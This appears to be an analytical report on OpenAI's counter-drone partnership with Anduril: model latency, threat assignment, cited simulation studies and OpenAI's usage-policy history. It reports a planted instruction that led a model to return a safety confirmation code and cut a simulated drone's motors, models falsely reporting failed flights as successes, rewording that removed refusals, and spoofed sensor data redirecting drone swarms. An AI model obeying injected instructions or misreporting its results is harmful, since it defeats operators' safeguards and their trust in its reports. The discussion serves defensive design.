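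A language model usually answers questions by searching a database and writing an answer from the matching records. The US military already does something like this with counter-drone test data. JIATF-401, the Army-led counter-drone task force, keeps the results of product trials in a central repository it calls a "tech arsenal". AI agents, which can search, compare and tabulate without a new instruction for each step, sort through the results, as Vincent reported in *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (2026).

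The task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said he can ask the tool, for example, which radars the military has tested in the last ten years that detect small drones between one and four kilometers away and cost no more than $15,000. He gets a table that ranks the products by performance. Ross said that AI does some things really well and others less well, but he didn't list which. He also said the tool is "only as good as the data that goes into it."

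That last caveat probably matters a lot here. The Pentagon published common test standards earlier in 2026, so the task force can fairly compare products it has tested since then. But a search that goes back ten years will also find older trials that measured different things, and a model could still rank them all in one table. Staff can check the table against the test records before they buy, which a crew under attack could not do. Vincent's report does not name the model's supplier, so the report isn't evidence that OpenAI or Anduril is involved.

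Reviewing past incidents also doesn't require quick answers, and the current methods could be much better. *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Cory Siskind, whose company Base Operations is building an analysis tool for the Air Force. She said that some troops on recent deployments had kept their records of drone sightings in spreadsheets and had to make a new briefing slide from them each day. In one process, someone plotted detections on a map, sent it to an agency and got a PowerPoint back two months later. Siskind has a commercial interest in describing these problems, but the Air Force apparently agrees that they exist, since it is expanding her company's contract by up to $2 million.

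Her tool uses telemetry and flight patterns to look for similar flights at different bases, and Vincent does not describe it as a language model. A language model would be more useful for the written part of the record, such as what the crew thought they saw and why they did not fire.

### Time and workload

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The delay is roughly:

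response time = time before the first token + number of tokens / tokens per second

For example, a language model that starts replying after 1 second and generates 75 tokens a second would finish a 150-token reply in 1 + 150/75 = 3 seconds. That is fast enough for an operator who has 100 seconds to deal with a drone, but too slow for a tracking loop that updates ten times a second. The loop would run 30 times before the reply was complete, and a drone flying at 40 m/s would travel 120 meters.

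The operator also has to read the reply, which may take longer than the model takes to write it. A 150-token reply is about 110 words, which takes nearly half a minute to read at 240 words a minute, while a 20-word alert takes about 5 seconds. If the model reasons before answering, generating 3,000 tokens of reasoning at the same speed as the reply would add another 40 seconds.

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) reports measured delays in the same range. In a simulated defense game, a low-cost model took a median of 2.0 seconds per call and a stronger one took 5.7 seconds.

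In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how such delays affect a model flying a drone by itself. At each step the model received a camera image and chose whether to fly toward a point, turn, stop to think or declare that it had arrived. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which needed 3.5 seconds per step, reached a stationary target in plain view in 87.5% of simulated runs but a moving one in only 55%. OpenAI's GPT-5, which needed 1.4 seconds, reached the stationary target in 55% of runs and the moving one in 62.5%. The researchers attribute the difference on moving targets to delay. This is plausible, but they compared only four leading models, which also differ in other ways.

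Gemini 3.7 Flash, the slower model, completed 50% of the missions when it flew four drones itself. It completed 93% when it had the less time-sensitive job of giving orders to four faster models, each flying one drone. This is some support for using a language model to direct the fast software in a counter-drone system.

Reducing operators' workload may be a better reason than speed to use a language model. Suppose 12 drones will arrive together in 100 seconds, and each needs 20 seconds of an operator's attention. The operator can deal with only five of them in time. Software that cut the time per drone to 8 seconds would let the operator deal with all 12 in 96 seconds.

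Software could help by ranking the drones, even if it saved no time. If three of the 12 are heading for a barracks and the operator picks five at random, an average of 3 × 5/12 = 1.25 of those three will get attention. A correct ranking would put all three first, but a wrong one could put them last, which would be worse than no ranking.

All these figures are invented, and nobody has published measurements of operators using OpenAI's models during a drone raid. The nearest official evidence comes from DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments in which crews work with AI planning tools. After the latest one, Elizabeth Frost, who led it for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental resources (Edwards 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). But the crews in that experiment were managing air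 and space operations, not defending a base.

### Ranking threats and assigning interceptors

Sorting drones by how soon they will arrive takes one line of ordinary code. Deciding which interceptor should go after which drone is harder, because the choice for one interceptor affects the choices for the others. The usual method scores every possible pairing on things like distance, speed and the importance of the drone's target, then looks for the set of pairings with the lowest total.

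Suppose each pairing of interceptor and drone gets a score, with lower being better. Interceptor A scores 2 against drone 1 and 3 against drone 2, while interceptor B scores 3 and 9. Choosing the lowest score first sends A after drone 1 and leaves B with drone 2, for a total of 11. Sending A after drone 2 and B after drone 1 totals only 6. With ten interceptors and ten drones there are 3,628,800 one-to-one arrangements, but a method from the 1950s called the Hungarian algorithm finds the one with the lowest total without trying them all. An ordinary computer can do this in a small fraction of a second. The weakness is that somebody has to decide beforehand how much distance should count in the scores compared with, say, the value of a fuel depot.

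*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) describes an attempt to avoid that step. Autenrieb and Ostermann, of the German Aerospace Center, simulated ten interceptors protecting three sites against ten incoming targets. At regular intervals, they gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the distances, closing speeds, threat levels and site priorities, and asked it to assign interceptors to targets. Ordinary code checked the format of each answer and switched to a conventional algorithm if the model repeatedly failed. Each query took one to two seconds, and the interceptors stopped all ten targets.

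The result is weaker than it sounds because the conventional algorithms stopped targets about as well as the model did. The targets also did not maneuver, and the published procedure starts from an assignment that the Hungarian algorithm has already computed. The researchers then told the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better, so a model that copied it every time might have scored just as well.

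Ullah and colleagues made a more demanding comparison. In their simulation, four defenders protect an area for 40 seconds against two or four intruders. Language models choose the defenders' tasks once a second, and conventional control code turns the tasks into movement ten times a second. The researchers compared three arrangements, each over 240 games:

| Who assigns the defenders | Games in which an intruder got through |
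|---|---|
| One model commands all four | 32% |
| Each defender's model chooses independently | 29% |
| Each defender's model adjusts its bids in a conventional auction | 15% |

Adding the auction, an ordinary algorithm that stops two defenders from chasing the same intruder, roughly halved the failures. The models in the auction could only choose among options the researchers had written in advance. When a low-cost model could set the auction's weights freely, intruders got through in 53% of games instead of 15%.

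GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, did better than the low-cost model without the prewritten options. On a perfect network with four intruders, intruders got through in 7 of 30 games against GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 23 of 30 against the low-cost model. But this only matched the low-cost model's result with the prewritten options. A system designer would have good reason to start with that restricted version, which is cheaper and faster.

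The simulation also overstates how well every model would perform in real time, because the researchers paused it while the model made each decision. Without the pauses, a model that takes 5.7 seconds per decision would make about seven decisions, instead of 40, in 40 seconds.

### Planning experiments and wargames

The Air Force's DASH experiments are the largest published comparison of AI tools with military crews on planning tasks. In the second, in summer 2025, the crews and the tools matched aircraft and weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the crews took 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Some of the software's options would not have worked. In one kind of mistake Claude described, the software recommended a weapon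 with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the tools were about as accurate as the crews.

The third experiment, in September 2025, had the strongest results. The tools planned operations in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. Of the best tool's plans, 97% were valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made (Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

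This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately took the crews outside their normal training, and the company behind the best tool had cleaned and reformatted all the data beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use. A counter-drone crew would face a familiar kind of problem with messy live data, so the tools' advantage would probably be smaller.

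Ohlund said early results from a follow-up in May 2026 also showed much faster decisions, although the analysis was still under way (Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). It isn't clear how many of the tools in any of these experiments used language models, but Ohlund's comments about the risk of invented output suggest at least some did.

Researchers have also put language models in charge of countries in wargames. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) covers 21 simulated nuclear crises between three leading models, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeats part of an earlier experiment in which one model plays eight nations over 14 simulated days, and a scoring system rates each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. These games are about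 national strategy, with time to deliberate, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can help someone tell a drone from a bird.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compares nine models. Several refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A counter-drone assistant could also be sensitive to wording. It might refuse a legitimate question during an attack, or a change of wording might remove a refusal that its designers were relying on.

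### From a spoken order to a machine task

An operator might say, "Get a camera on that thing to the south." Speech software would turn this into text, and the model would have to work out that "that thing" is track 17, find a camera with a view of it and produce a structured command. Lattice would then check that the track exists and that the camera is free before moving the camera. This could save the operator several clicks, but if the model misunderstood the request, the camera could end up pointing at the wrong object.

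Language models are already fairly good at this sort of translation. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) gave models a set of 98 functions, such as taking off or flying to a point, and used flight records to score 1,010 simulated flights. On one of two common autopilot systems, eight of 11 models passed at least 90% of six routine missions.

They were much worse at timing. When asked for a hold of about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of it in only 26 of 110 trials. A language model has no clock of its own, so anything with a deadline has to run in ordinary code.

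The models also reported 62 of 124 failed flights as successes. In 23 of those 62 cases, the model had received a true but misleading message, most often the word "success" after the software had accepted a movement command but before the drone had moved. The same confusion could easily arise in a counter-drone system. If Lattice confirms only that it has accepted an order, but the model reports that the interceptor is on its way, the operator may turn to the next drone too soon. The operator's display should take the interceptor's status from the sensors, not from the model.

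Ramos Silva and Burke tested two kinds of safeguard. For dangerous commands, their software required the model to confirm by sending back a one-time code. After the researchers planted a malicious instruction in its input, a model sent back the code and cut the motors of a simulated drone in flight. To be a real check, the confirmation has to come from someone other than the model. A geographic boundary enforced by ordinary code worked better. In 62 trials, models issued commands that would have taken the drone across the boundary, and the software blocked every one.

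### Connections and hardware

The most capable models run in data centers, so a base needs a working connection to use them. Congestion, damage or jamming can slow or cut that connection. Ullah and colleagues found that when they limited the range of the defenders' radios, only 61% of the central commander's new orders arrived, and the share of games in which intruders got through was 18 percentage points higher than on a perfect network.

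One answer is to design the system so that it still works without the model. Ramos Silva and Burke gave their server an entire flight plan in advance, and it completed a 38-minute flight despite a four-minute disconnection. Similarly, Lattice could keep tracking drones and showing them to the operator if the model stopped responding. An operator who had come to depend on the model's summaries might struggle when they stopped, so crews would also have to train without them.

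The other answer is to run a smaller model at the base, which in practice usually means an open-weight model, one whose maker has published its parameters. Memory is the first limit:

memory for the model ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 14 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, needs about 7 GB before it has any working space. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), in *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, ran models of this size on a laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory. They asked ten multiple-choice questions about a Brazilian Air Force manual:

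| Model | Answer only | With a short justification |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 8 of 10 correct, 43 seconds each | 8 of 10 correct, 122 seconds each |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion | 8 of 10 correct, 142 seconds each | 8 of 10 correct, 228 seconds each |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 7 of 10 correct, 3 seconds each | 5 of 10 correct, 44 seconds each |

The two larger models did not fit in the graphics memory, so the laptop kept moving data back and forth, which made both too slow to be useful in a 100-second engagement. The smallest model was fast enough but made more mistakes, especially when it had to explain its answers.

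These models were already old in 2026, and a large base could install a server with much more memory. A small outpost like Tower 22 would have less power, cooling and technical help. OpenAI's later Pentagon contract keeps its models in the cloud, but it is not publicly known whether the Anduril work had a similar restriction.

### What "trained on" Anduril's data could mean

OpenAI and Anduril have not said what kind of training they meant. Three approaches are plausible, and they could combine them.

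The first is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, specialized collection of examples. An example might pair the data on a past track with an expert's written assessment. The training software adjusts the model to make the expert's words more probable, by reducing the following quantity for each token:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

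If the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69.

Fine-tuning can work well for a narrow job. Park and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on examples they made from public images with depth measurements. Its success rate on flying tasks rose from zero to 31% in simulation, and it beat the leading models on a real drone, partly because it needed only 0.6 seconds per step. But fine-tuning needs good examples, and real engagements are fairly rare. The Coyote's 170 interceptions by 2024 would be a small training set. Anduril may have far more recordings of test flights, birds and harmless drones.

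Retrieval, the second approach, leaves the model unchanged and gives it relevant documents to read. The system that Dantas and colleagues built cuts manuals into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds the 20 closest passages, re-ranks them with a second model and gives the language model the best five or fewer. The answer includes references that the analyst can check. Adding a new type of drone requires only a new document, not retraining.

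With the fastest settings that kept its best score of 8 out of 10, the system answered the ten questions in 7.1 minutes. Four human analysts with the manual took an average of 26.5 minutes, but three of them got every question right and the fourth also scored 8.

Anduril could also use its recordings to train a separate model for sensor data, such as radar tracks, radio signals or camera images. This model could be small and fast, and would send the language model a short label, like "probably a fixed-wing drone, 85%". General-purpose models may not be able to replace it. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the best score on one set of aerial photographs, at about 52%. This is only indirect evidence, because the photographs show cluttered streets from above rather than drones from below, and OpenAI has released stronger models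 since.

The press release, read literally, describes fine-tuning, but the Anduril spokesperson's account to Defense One fits retrieval equally well. Retrieval would also be the easiest approach to try first.

### Invented facts, overconfidence and bad data

A language model can write a fluent but false sentence, called a hallucination. In a summary of a drone raid, it might give a track the wrong heading or leave a drone out. Small error rates add up when there are many tracks. If a model describes each track correctly 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a summary of 40 tracks has about a 45% chance (0.98^40) of containing no mistakes. Software can reduce the risk by copying numbers directly from Lattice and letting the model write only the words around them.

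Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations in the third Air Force experiment. That is encouraging, but the best tool there worked from carefully prepared documents. In Ramos Silva and Burke's flights, no misleading message could explain 34 of the 62 false reports of success.

A model can also be overconfident. If a well-calibrated model labels 100 tracks as 90% likely to be hostile, about 90 of them will be. If only 60 are, the labels could lead a crew to fire when it should have checked the camera. Asking the model for reasons doesn't necessarily help. Llama 3.1 gave more wrong answers when Dantas and colleagues made it justify its answers, and a good explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

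A sample answer in Autenrieb and Ostermann's paper shows that an explanation can fail to match the decision it describes. The explanation describes reassigning two interceptors, but the list of assignments is identical to the previous one in the sample prompt. The answer may only illustrate the format, but an operator who read just the explanation would wrongly believe the assignments had changed. Software could catch the mismatch by comparing the two lists.

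A model can also reason well but be misled by false information. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) describes how false sensor reports can redirect a group of drones without changing the model that plans for them. Ullah and colleagues tested something similar by having one defender report false positions. Intruders got past a low-cost commander in 22 of 60 games, up from 15 of 60 with honest reports. With GPT-6.1 Sol in command, they got through in only 4 of 60, so a stronger model seems to help, at least against this kind of deception.

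The language model helped less when the pictures were misleading. In a smaller test, Ullah and colleagues added birds and civilian drones and showed the models an image of each object. GPT-6.1 Sol lost no defenders to harmless objects. But when the intruders' images showed drones built to look like birds, it left the intruders alone in about 60% of its decisions, even though some were flying faster than any bird in the simulation could. Adding a sentence to the instructions to warn that some intruders might be disguised as birds cut this to between 0% and 25%, depending on the model's role. The warning helped the low-cost model much less, and it still ignored or played down roughly half of the disguised intruders.

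## Did the partnership fit OpenAI's own rules?

OpenAI said the partnership fit its rules. Its usage policy would have prohibited the deal a year earlier, because it banned military work outright until January 2024. The policy in force when the Anduril deal became public was looser, and people disagreed about what it allowed.

### How the policy changed

Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, recalls in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that OpenAI's rules banned all military use when she joined in 2021. Colleagues often asked her for feedback on these rules.

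At the start of 2024, OpenAI still prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Defending an air base is a military activity, so the Anduril deal would have broken that rule even if its purpose was good.

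It's less clear how strictly OpenAI enforced the ban. In 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it. That same year the Pentagon was experimenting with OpenAI's models through Microsoft, according to a Wired investigation summarized in Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*.

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI replaced the ban with a more general rule against using the service "to harm yourself or others". Its examples included developing or using weapons, injuring others and destroying property. OpenAI did not announce that it had removed the words "military and warfare", and said it had rewritten the page to make it clearer and more readable.

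When The Intercept asked whether the new rule covered all military use, Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, declined to say. But he wrote that nobody, the military included, could use OpenAI's models to injure people, damage property, or make or use weapons. He added that OpenAI wanted to do some national security work, and gave the example of cybersecurity tools for DARPA.

Twice that year, OpenAI summarized the rule in a slightly weaker form that left out using weapons. In January, it told The Washington Times (2024) that it did not allow developing weapons, but did not mention using them. *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security* (OpenAI, 2024), a statement from 24 October, made the same omission. The omission was probably just shorthand, since the policy itself had not changed. It matters here because Anduril already had weapons, and the question was whether OpenAI would help soldiers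 use them.

In the October statement, OpenAI also described how it vetted military partners. Its product policy and national security teams would check each proposed use against the usage policy and for consistency with democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. Its examples of work it might take on were scientific research, logistics, translation, summarization and reducing civilian harm. OpenAI announced the Anduril partnership 41 days later. Air defense wasn't among the examples, though summarizing data for operators arguably falls under summarization.

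OpenAI has revised the policy three times since the deal. Its changelog describes the revision of 29 January 2025 only as clarifying "prohibitions under applicable laws". The next revision, *Usage policies* (2025), took effect on 29 October 2025 and banned "weapons development, procurement, or use", specifying that this included conventional weapons. It also required customers to get OpenAI's approval for any national security or intelligence work, and banned automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review.

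OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. OpenAI kept the weapons ban word for word but added that it may grant "case-by-case exceptions" to specific partners for uses that it would otherwise prohibit but considers beneficial to society. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. OpenAI gives national security as an example of where it might grant one.

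| In force from | Rule on weapons and harm | Rule on military or national security work |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development" | No "military and warfare" use |
| 10 January 2024 | No harming others, which includes developing or using weapons, injuring people and destroying property | Ban deleted |
| 29 October 2025 | No "weapons development, procurement, or use" | Only with OpenAI's "review and approval" |
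| 20 November 2026 | Same words, but OpenAI may grant exceptions | Same approval rule, extended to law enforcement |

The January 2024 text applies to the announcement. Later versions matter for any work that continued, although their effect on Anduril is hard to determine from outside. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) says that existing agreements still apply, along with any permissions written into them, so if OpenAI gave Anduril a written permission in 2024, it may still be valid.

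### The case OpenAI made

Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told MIT Technology Review that the work covered only defense against drones and did not involve developing "systems designed to harm others". She said it was therefore consistent with the company's policies.

There is a good argument that defending against drones fits OpenAI's January 2024 rule. OpenAI based the rule on the principle of not harming others, and listed weapons, injury and property damage as examples of harm. Stopping a drone that is carrying explosives toward a barracks prevents harm. People generally read rules against violence as allowing self-defense, even without a written exception. It would be strange to treat a customer who used ChatGPT to stop a bombing the same as one who used it to plan a bombing, even though both would be dealing with explosives.

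The argument also fits the press release, in which the companies gave the models only information-handling tasks.

But Bourgeois's phrase, "systems designed to harm others," is narrower than the rule it was meant to satisfy. It covers developing weapons and injuring people but leaves out using weapons and destroying property, the two parts of the rule that a counter-drone system is most likely to break.

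### Is a drone property, and is an interceptor a weapon?

Destroying an attack drone usually injures nobody, because nobody is aboard, but it does destroy property. Felix had said in January that OpenAI's rule against destroying property applied to the military too.

OpenAI could reply that it meant only property the user had no right to destroy, which wouldn't include an attacker's bomb. That would be a sensible rule, but it isn't what the company wrote. In the same passage, OpenAI banned "unauthorized activities that violate the security of any service or system". The word "unauthorized" exempts people with permission, such as a security tester hired by a company, but OpenAI included no similar word in its ban on destroying property.

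Read literally, the policy oddly allows a model to help soldiers jam a drone's radio link, if they have authority to do it and the drone lands intact, but not to help them ram the same drone with an Anvil. It's hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI intended this. They were writing for ordinary customers and were presumably thinking of vandals and arsonists, not air defense. The property clause is a real problem for OpenAI's position, but the case against the deal shouldn't rest on it alone.

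The partnership is harder to reconcile with the rule about weapons. Anduril's Roadrunner and Anvil are designed to destroy aircraft. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specializes in the safety of autonomous systems, objected in MIT Technology Review that defensive weapons are still weapons. She is right about the policy, because none of the versions above distinguishes between defensive and offensive weapons.

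Khlaaf had criticized the January rewrite too. She told The Intercept that the old policy clearly disallowed military work, while the new one emphasized "flexibility and compliance with the law". This worried her because a lot of weapons work is legal. She also argued that language models were too inaccurate for warfare and would add to civilian casualties. That concern applies less to defending a remote base from drones than to bombing a city, though a mistaken shot at a friendly or civilian aircraft could still kill people.

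Her objection shows that Anduril's interceptors are weapons, but not that OpenAI's models would help develop or use them. That depends on how much of the surrounding system counts as part of the weapon.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, anticipated this problem 11 months before the deal. She told The Intercept that the new wording might let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development "narrowly defined". She thought it would be disingenuous to contribute to a fighting system while denying any part in the weapons, because command and control belongs to the same system as the weapons. Her objection closely fits the Anduril deal because Lattice is command and control software.

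Shoker makes a similar point about autonomous weapons. She writes that the trigger involves the least AI. Most of the AI goes into finding, identifying and choosing the target, so a company that promises only not to work on the trigger hasn't given up much.

Albergotti (2026) takes the other side in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, arguing that AI is a tool and not itself a weapon, and that the people in the military who use it will be the ones held accountable. The same is true of a gunsight, but someone who aims through one is still using a weapon, and the policy covered use.

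Still, the definition of using weapons needs a limit. If it covered everything that helps an army fight, it would include payroll software. A workable limit would probably depend on how directly the model's output leads to a shot. The table applies that test to some possible tasks. The judgments are inferences, and only the first three tasks clearly match what the companies announced.

| Task for the model | Developing a weapon? | Helping someone use a weapon? |
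|---|---|---|
| Summarize old incident logs for trainers | No | No |
| Connect a radar track to a written warning so that people take cover | No | No |
| Rank incoming drones for an operator who is choosing what to shoot | No | Probably |
| Turn "engage track 17" into a command to an interceptor | Arguably | Yes |
| Improve an interceptor's ability to recognize its target | Yes | Yes |

One model could do several of these jobs in the same minute. An operator who reads a summary to decide whether to sound the alarm may use the same summary to decide whether to fire. OpenAI did not publish a list of permitted tasks, which would have avoided much of the difficulty.

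### Crewed aircraft

Bourgeois described work on drones only, but the companies' press release also listed "legacy manned platforms" among the threats. Shooting down a crewed aircraft will usually injure or kill the people in it, so the argument that the system only destroys machines fails in that case.

The phrase is in the companies' description of the threat, not in their list of what the models would do, so it would be unfair to treat it as a plan to use OpenAI's models against pilots. But OpenAI's employees had good reason to ask about it, because a model that can summarize or rank tracks of drones can do the same for tracks of crewed aircraft.

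Engineers could have Lattice send the model only tracks that Lattice's classifier has labeled as drones. This filter would be about as reliable as the classifier, and least reliable when a mistake mattered most. A jet-powered attack drone and a small crewed jet may look fairly similar on radar until a camera gets a clear view. If Lattice labeled the crewed jet as a drone, the filter would pass its track to the model with nothing to indicate the error.

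A strict filter would also keep operators from getting warnings about friendly helicopters and airliners, because the model would never receive those tracks. Operators need to know about these aircraft to avoid shooting them down. A better design would let the model describe every aircraft but recommend action only against drones. Neither company has said whether it did anything like this.

### Could the same tools support an attack?

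Some counter-drone methods could be used for attack with very few changes. For example, the scoring method that matches interceptors with incoming drones could also match attack drones with trucks. If the scores stayed the same, the matches would too, because the method has no information about who started the fight.

A language model that ranks threats could similarly be used for defense or offense. It might be instructed to list 12 objects by importance and by how soon something can reach them. The objects would be incoming drones on defense, with those heading for a barracks ranked most important, but they might be enemy vehicles on offense. To switch between the two, an engineer would change the instructions and the data feed, and could leave the model unchanged.

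Other parts of the work would be hard to reuse for other purposes. If Anduril fine-tuned a model on records of small drones in flight, the model would learn how drones move and how operators describe them, which would be little help in finding an artillery battery. The more specialized the training, the stronger OpenAI's claim that the result was for defense. A general model that looked up information in a database would be easier to adapt.

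Even a counter-drone system that stays in place can contribute to an attack. A model's summary of radio-frequency sensor readings might include the location of a drone's pilot, such as a farmhouse 3 km away. The system's crew could use this location to break the drone's radio link, and an artillery unit could use it to kill the pilot. Counter-drone defenses can also protect troops who are advancing.

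The Decoder noted that Anduril was also developing autonomous drones capable of lethal attacks. Lattice is the company's common software for sending tasks to machines, so OpenAI's promise that the work was defensive depended on keeping Lattice's counter-drone use separate from its other uses.

Shoker advises readers to pay attention whenever a company says its technology isn't for "offensive" purposes. She compares such statements to Google's 2018 claim that its object-detection software for Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage, was "non-offensive". She thinks companies say this either to quiet criticism or because they misunderstand how people and machines share the work in war.

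By 2026 OpenAI no longer relied on the distinction. In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, published on 8 July, it wrote that it did not think "a categorical distinction between offense and defense" was the right line. OpenAI's reason, similar to the critics', was that the same capability can be offensive or defensive depending on its purpose, context and intended effects.

OpenAI drew a different conclusion from this than the critics had. Its principles allow it to support both offensive and defensive operations, and they don't rule out work on targeting. OpenAI promises "heightened scrutiny" for systems that perform critical targeting functions, and it considers how close a system is to the use of force. It still refuses to support uses of force without what it calls appropriate human judgment. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*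 (2026), the principles apply to existing and future partnerships, which would presumably include Anduril if that work is still going on.

OpenAI no longer uses the word "defensive" as a limit, which matters to anyone the word reassured in 2024. The change doesn't prove that OpenAI was dishonest then. A company can promise that one project will be defensive only and later decide that the category is a poor basis for a general policy.

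### What OpenAI could check

A limit on use is more effective if someone can detect violations. How much OpenAI could detect depends mainly on where its models ran, which neither company has disclosed.

If OpenAI's models ran in its own cloud, the company could log requests, run classifiers (programs that flag suspicious requests) and cut off access. If they ran on Anduril's hardware in the field, perhaps without a connection, OpenAI might see nothing unless Anduril sent it the records. When OpenAI defended its Pentagon contract in February 2026, it said that a cloud-only arrangement would let it "independently verify" that the military respected its limits, and that models on edge devices might end up in autonomous lethal weapons.

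That reasoning raises a problem for the Anduril deal, because edge deployment would suit bases with poor connections. If OpenAI allowed edge deployment, then by its own later standard it gave up its best means of checking how its models were used.

Even with cloud access, OpenAI might not be able to tell whether a use was defensive. If its log contained a request to rank 12 tracks by speed and distance, a reviewer could probably tell that the request was military, but would need to know what the tracks were, where the base was and what the operator did with the ranking to tell whether it was defensive. Much of that could be classified. Anduril could also remove labels from the data for ordinary security reasons before sending it, leaving OpenAI with a list of numbers.

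Albergotti describes these models as the most general-purpose software ever built, and doubts that any company could guarantee that nobody would misuse them, even if the Pentagon let it dictate the contract terms. This seems right, but it still makes sense for a company to look for misuse, just as banks look for fraud even though they can't guarantee they'll catch all of it.

Staff with security clearances could see some of the context that logs leave out. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) questions how much a few OpenAI engineers could oversee in a department with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians. The Anduril project would have been far smaller, so a few people might have been enough, but OpenAI never said it had assigned anyone to oversee it.

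OpenAI also may not have had the authority to stop a problem it saw. In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company doesn't "get to make operational decisions" about the Pentagon's use of its technology, according to a source quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. He was talking about a different contract. Anduril is a private company, so OpenAI might have had more freedom to set conditions or withdraw from that partnership.

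It isn't certain which rules OpenAI would apply to a partner like Anduril, a commercial company whose customers are mostly armed forces. In a May 2026 letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) described its policy restrictions as covering "commercial users" and listed its limits on Pentagon work separately. The usage policy presumably applied to Anduril, along with the terms of the two firms' agreement, which they have not published.

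The remaining check is the review that OpenAI said it carried out before approving a partnership. OpenAI did not publish its findings on Anduril. The reviewers might have seen technical designs, restricted the models to certain tasks and asked hard questions about crewed aircraft, but even a thorough review before the work starts can't detect a change of use two years later. In its 2026 principles, OpenAI accepted that its visibility into highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited".

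### The argument inside and outside the company

Some of OpenAI's employees raised these problems on internal forums on the day of the announcement. The Washington Post saw their messages, and The Decoder summarized its report. Several doubted that OpenAI could confine the technology to drone defense and asked for more openness about the deal. One complained that the company was playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer. Another worried about OpenAI's reputation. Others supported the partnership, and the report does not indicate how many people were on each side.

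Executives responded quickly, repeating that the work was solely defensive. They argued that democratically elected governments should have access to the best technology, since authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Some employees replied that the United States also supplies weapons to authoritarian allies.

That reply exposes a gap in management's argument, because the press release covered "U.S. and allied" forces and some allies are not democracies. OpenAI partly conceded this in its 2026 principles, writing that being an ally was "not enough on its own" and that it would also consider a partner's respect for rights and the quality of its oversight. In 2024, OpenAI had published no such test, only a general commitment to democratic values.

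Management's point about authoritarian states is a reason to do military work, but neither it nor the employees' worry about reputation helps determine whether a particular project follows the usage policy. Only the employees' question about crewed aircraft was directly relevant to the rules, and a promise of good intentions did not answer it.

According to GZERO Media's *The AI military-industrial complex is here*, Altman stood by the decision and said OpenAI was "proud to help keep safe the people who risk their lives" for the country. A few years earlier, Google had given up a lucrative Pentagon contract after its employees objected, Defense One noted. There is no sign that the protest at OpenAI came close to having that effect.

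One outside supporter of the deal was Emelia Probasco, a former Navy surface warfare officer who studies military uses of AI at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She discussed the partnership in a Washington Post op-ed on 23 December 2024, which has the same title as CSET's *Partnership with AI companies is just what the military needs* (2024).

The practical argument for such partnerships is that the armed forces don't build leading language models, so without the companies they would have to use weaker ones or go without. Engineers who know a model well are also more likely to know where it fails. If OpenAI had declined, Anduril could have used another company's model or an open-weight one, and OpenAI would have had no say in how that model was used. But this argument would justify almost any military contract. It is more convincing for a project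 whose worst likely failure is a missed drone than for one that picks people to kill.

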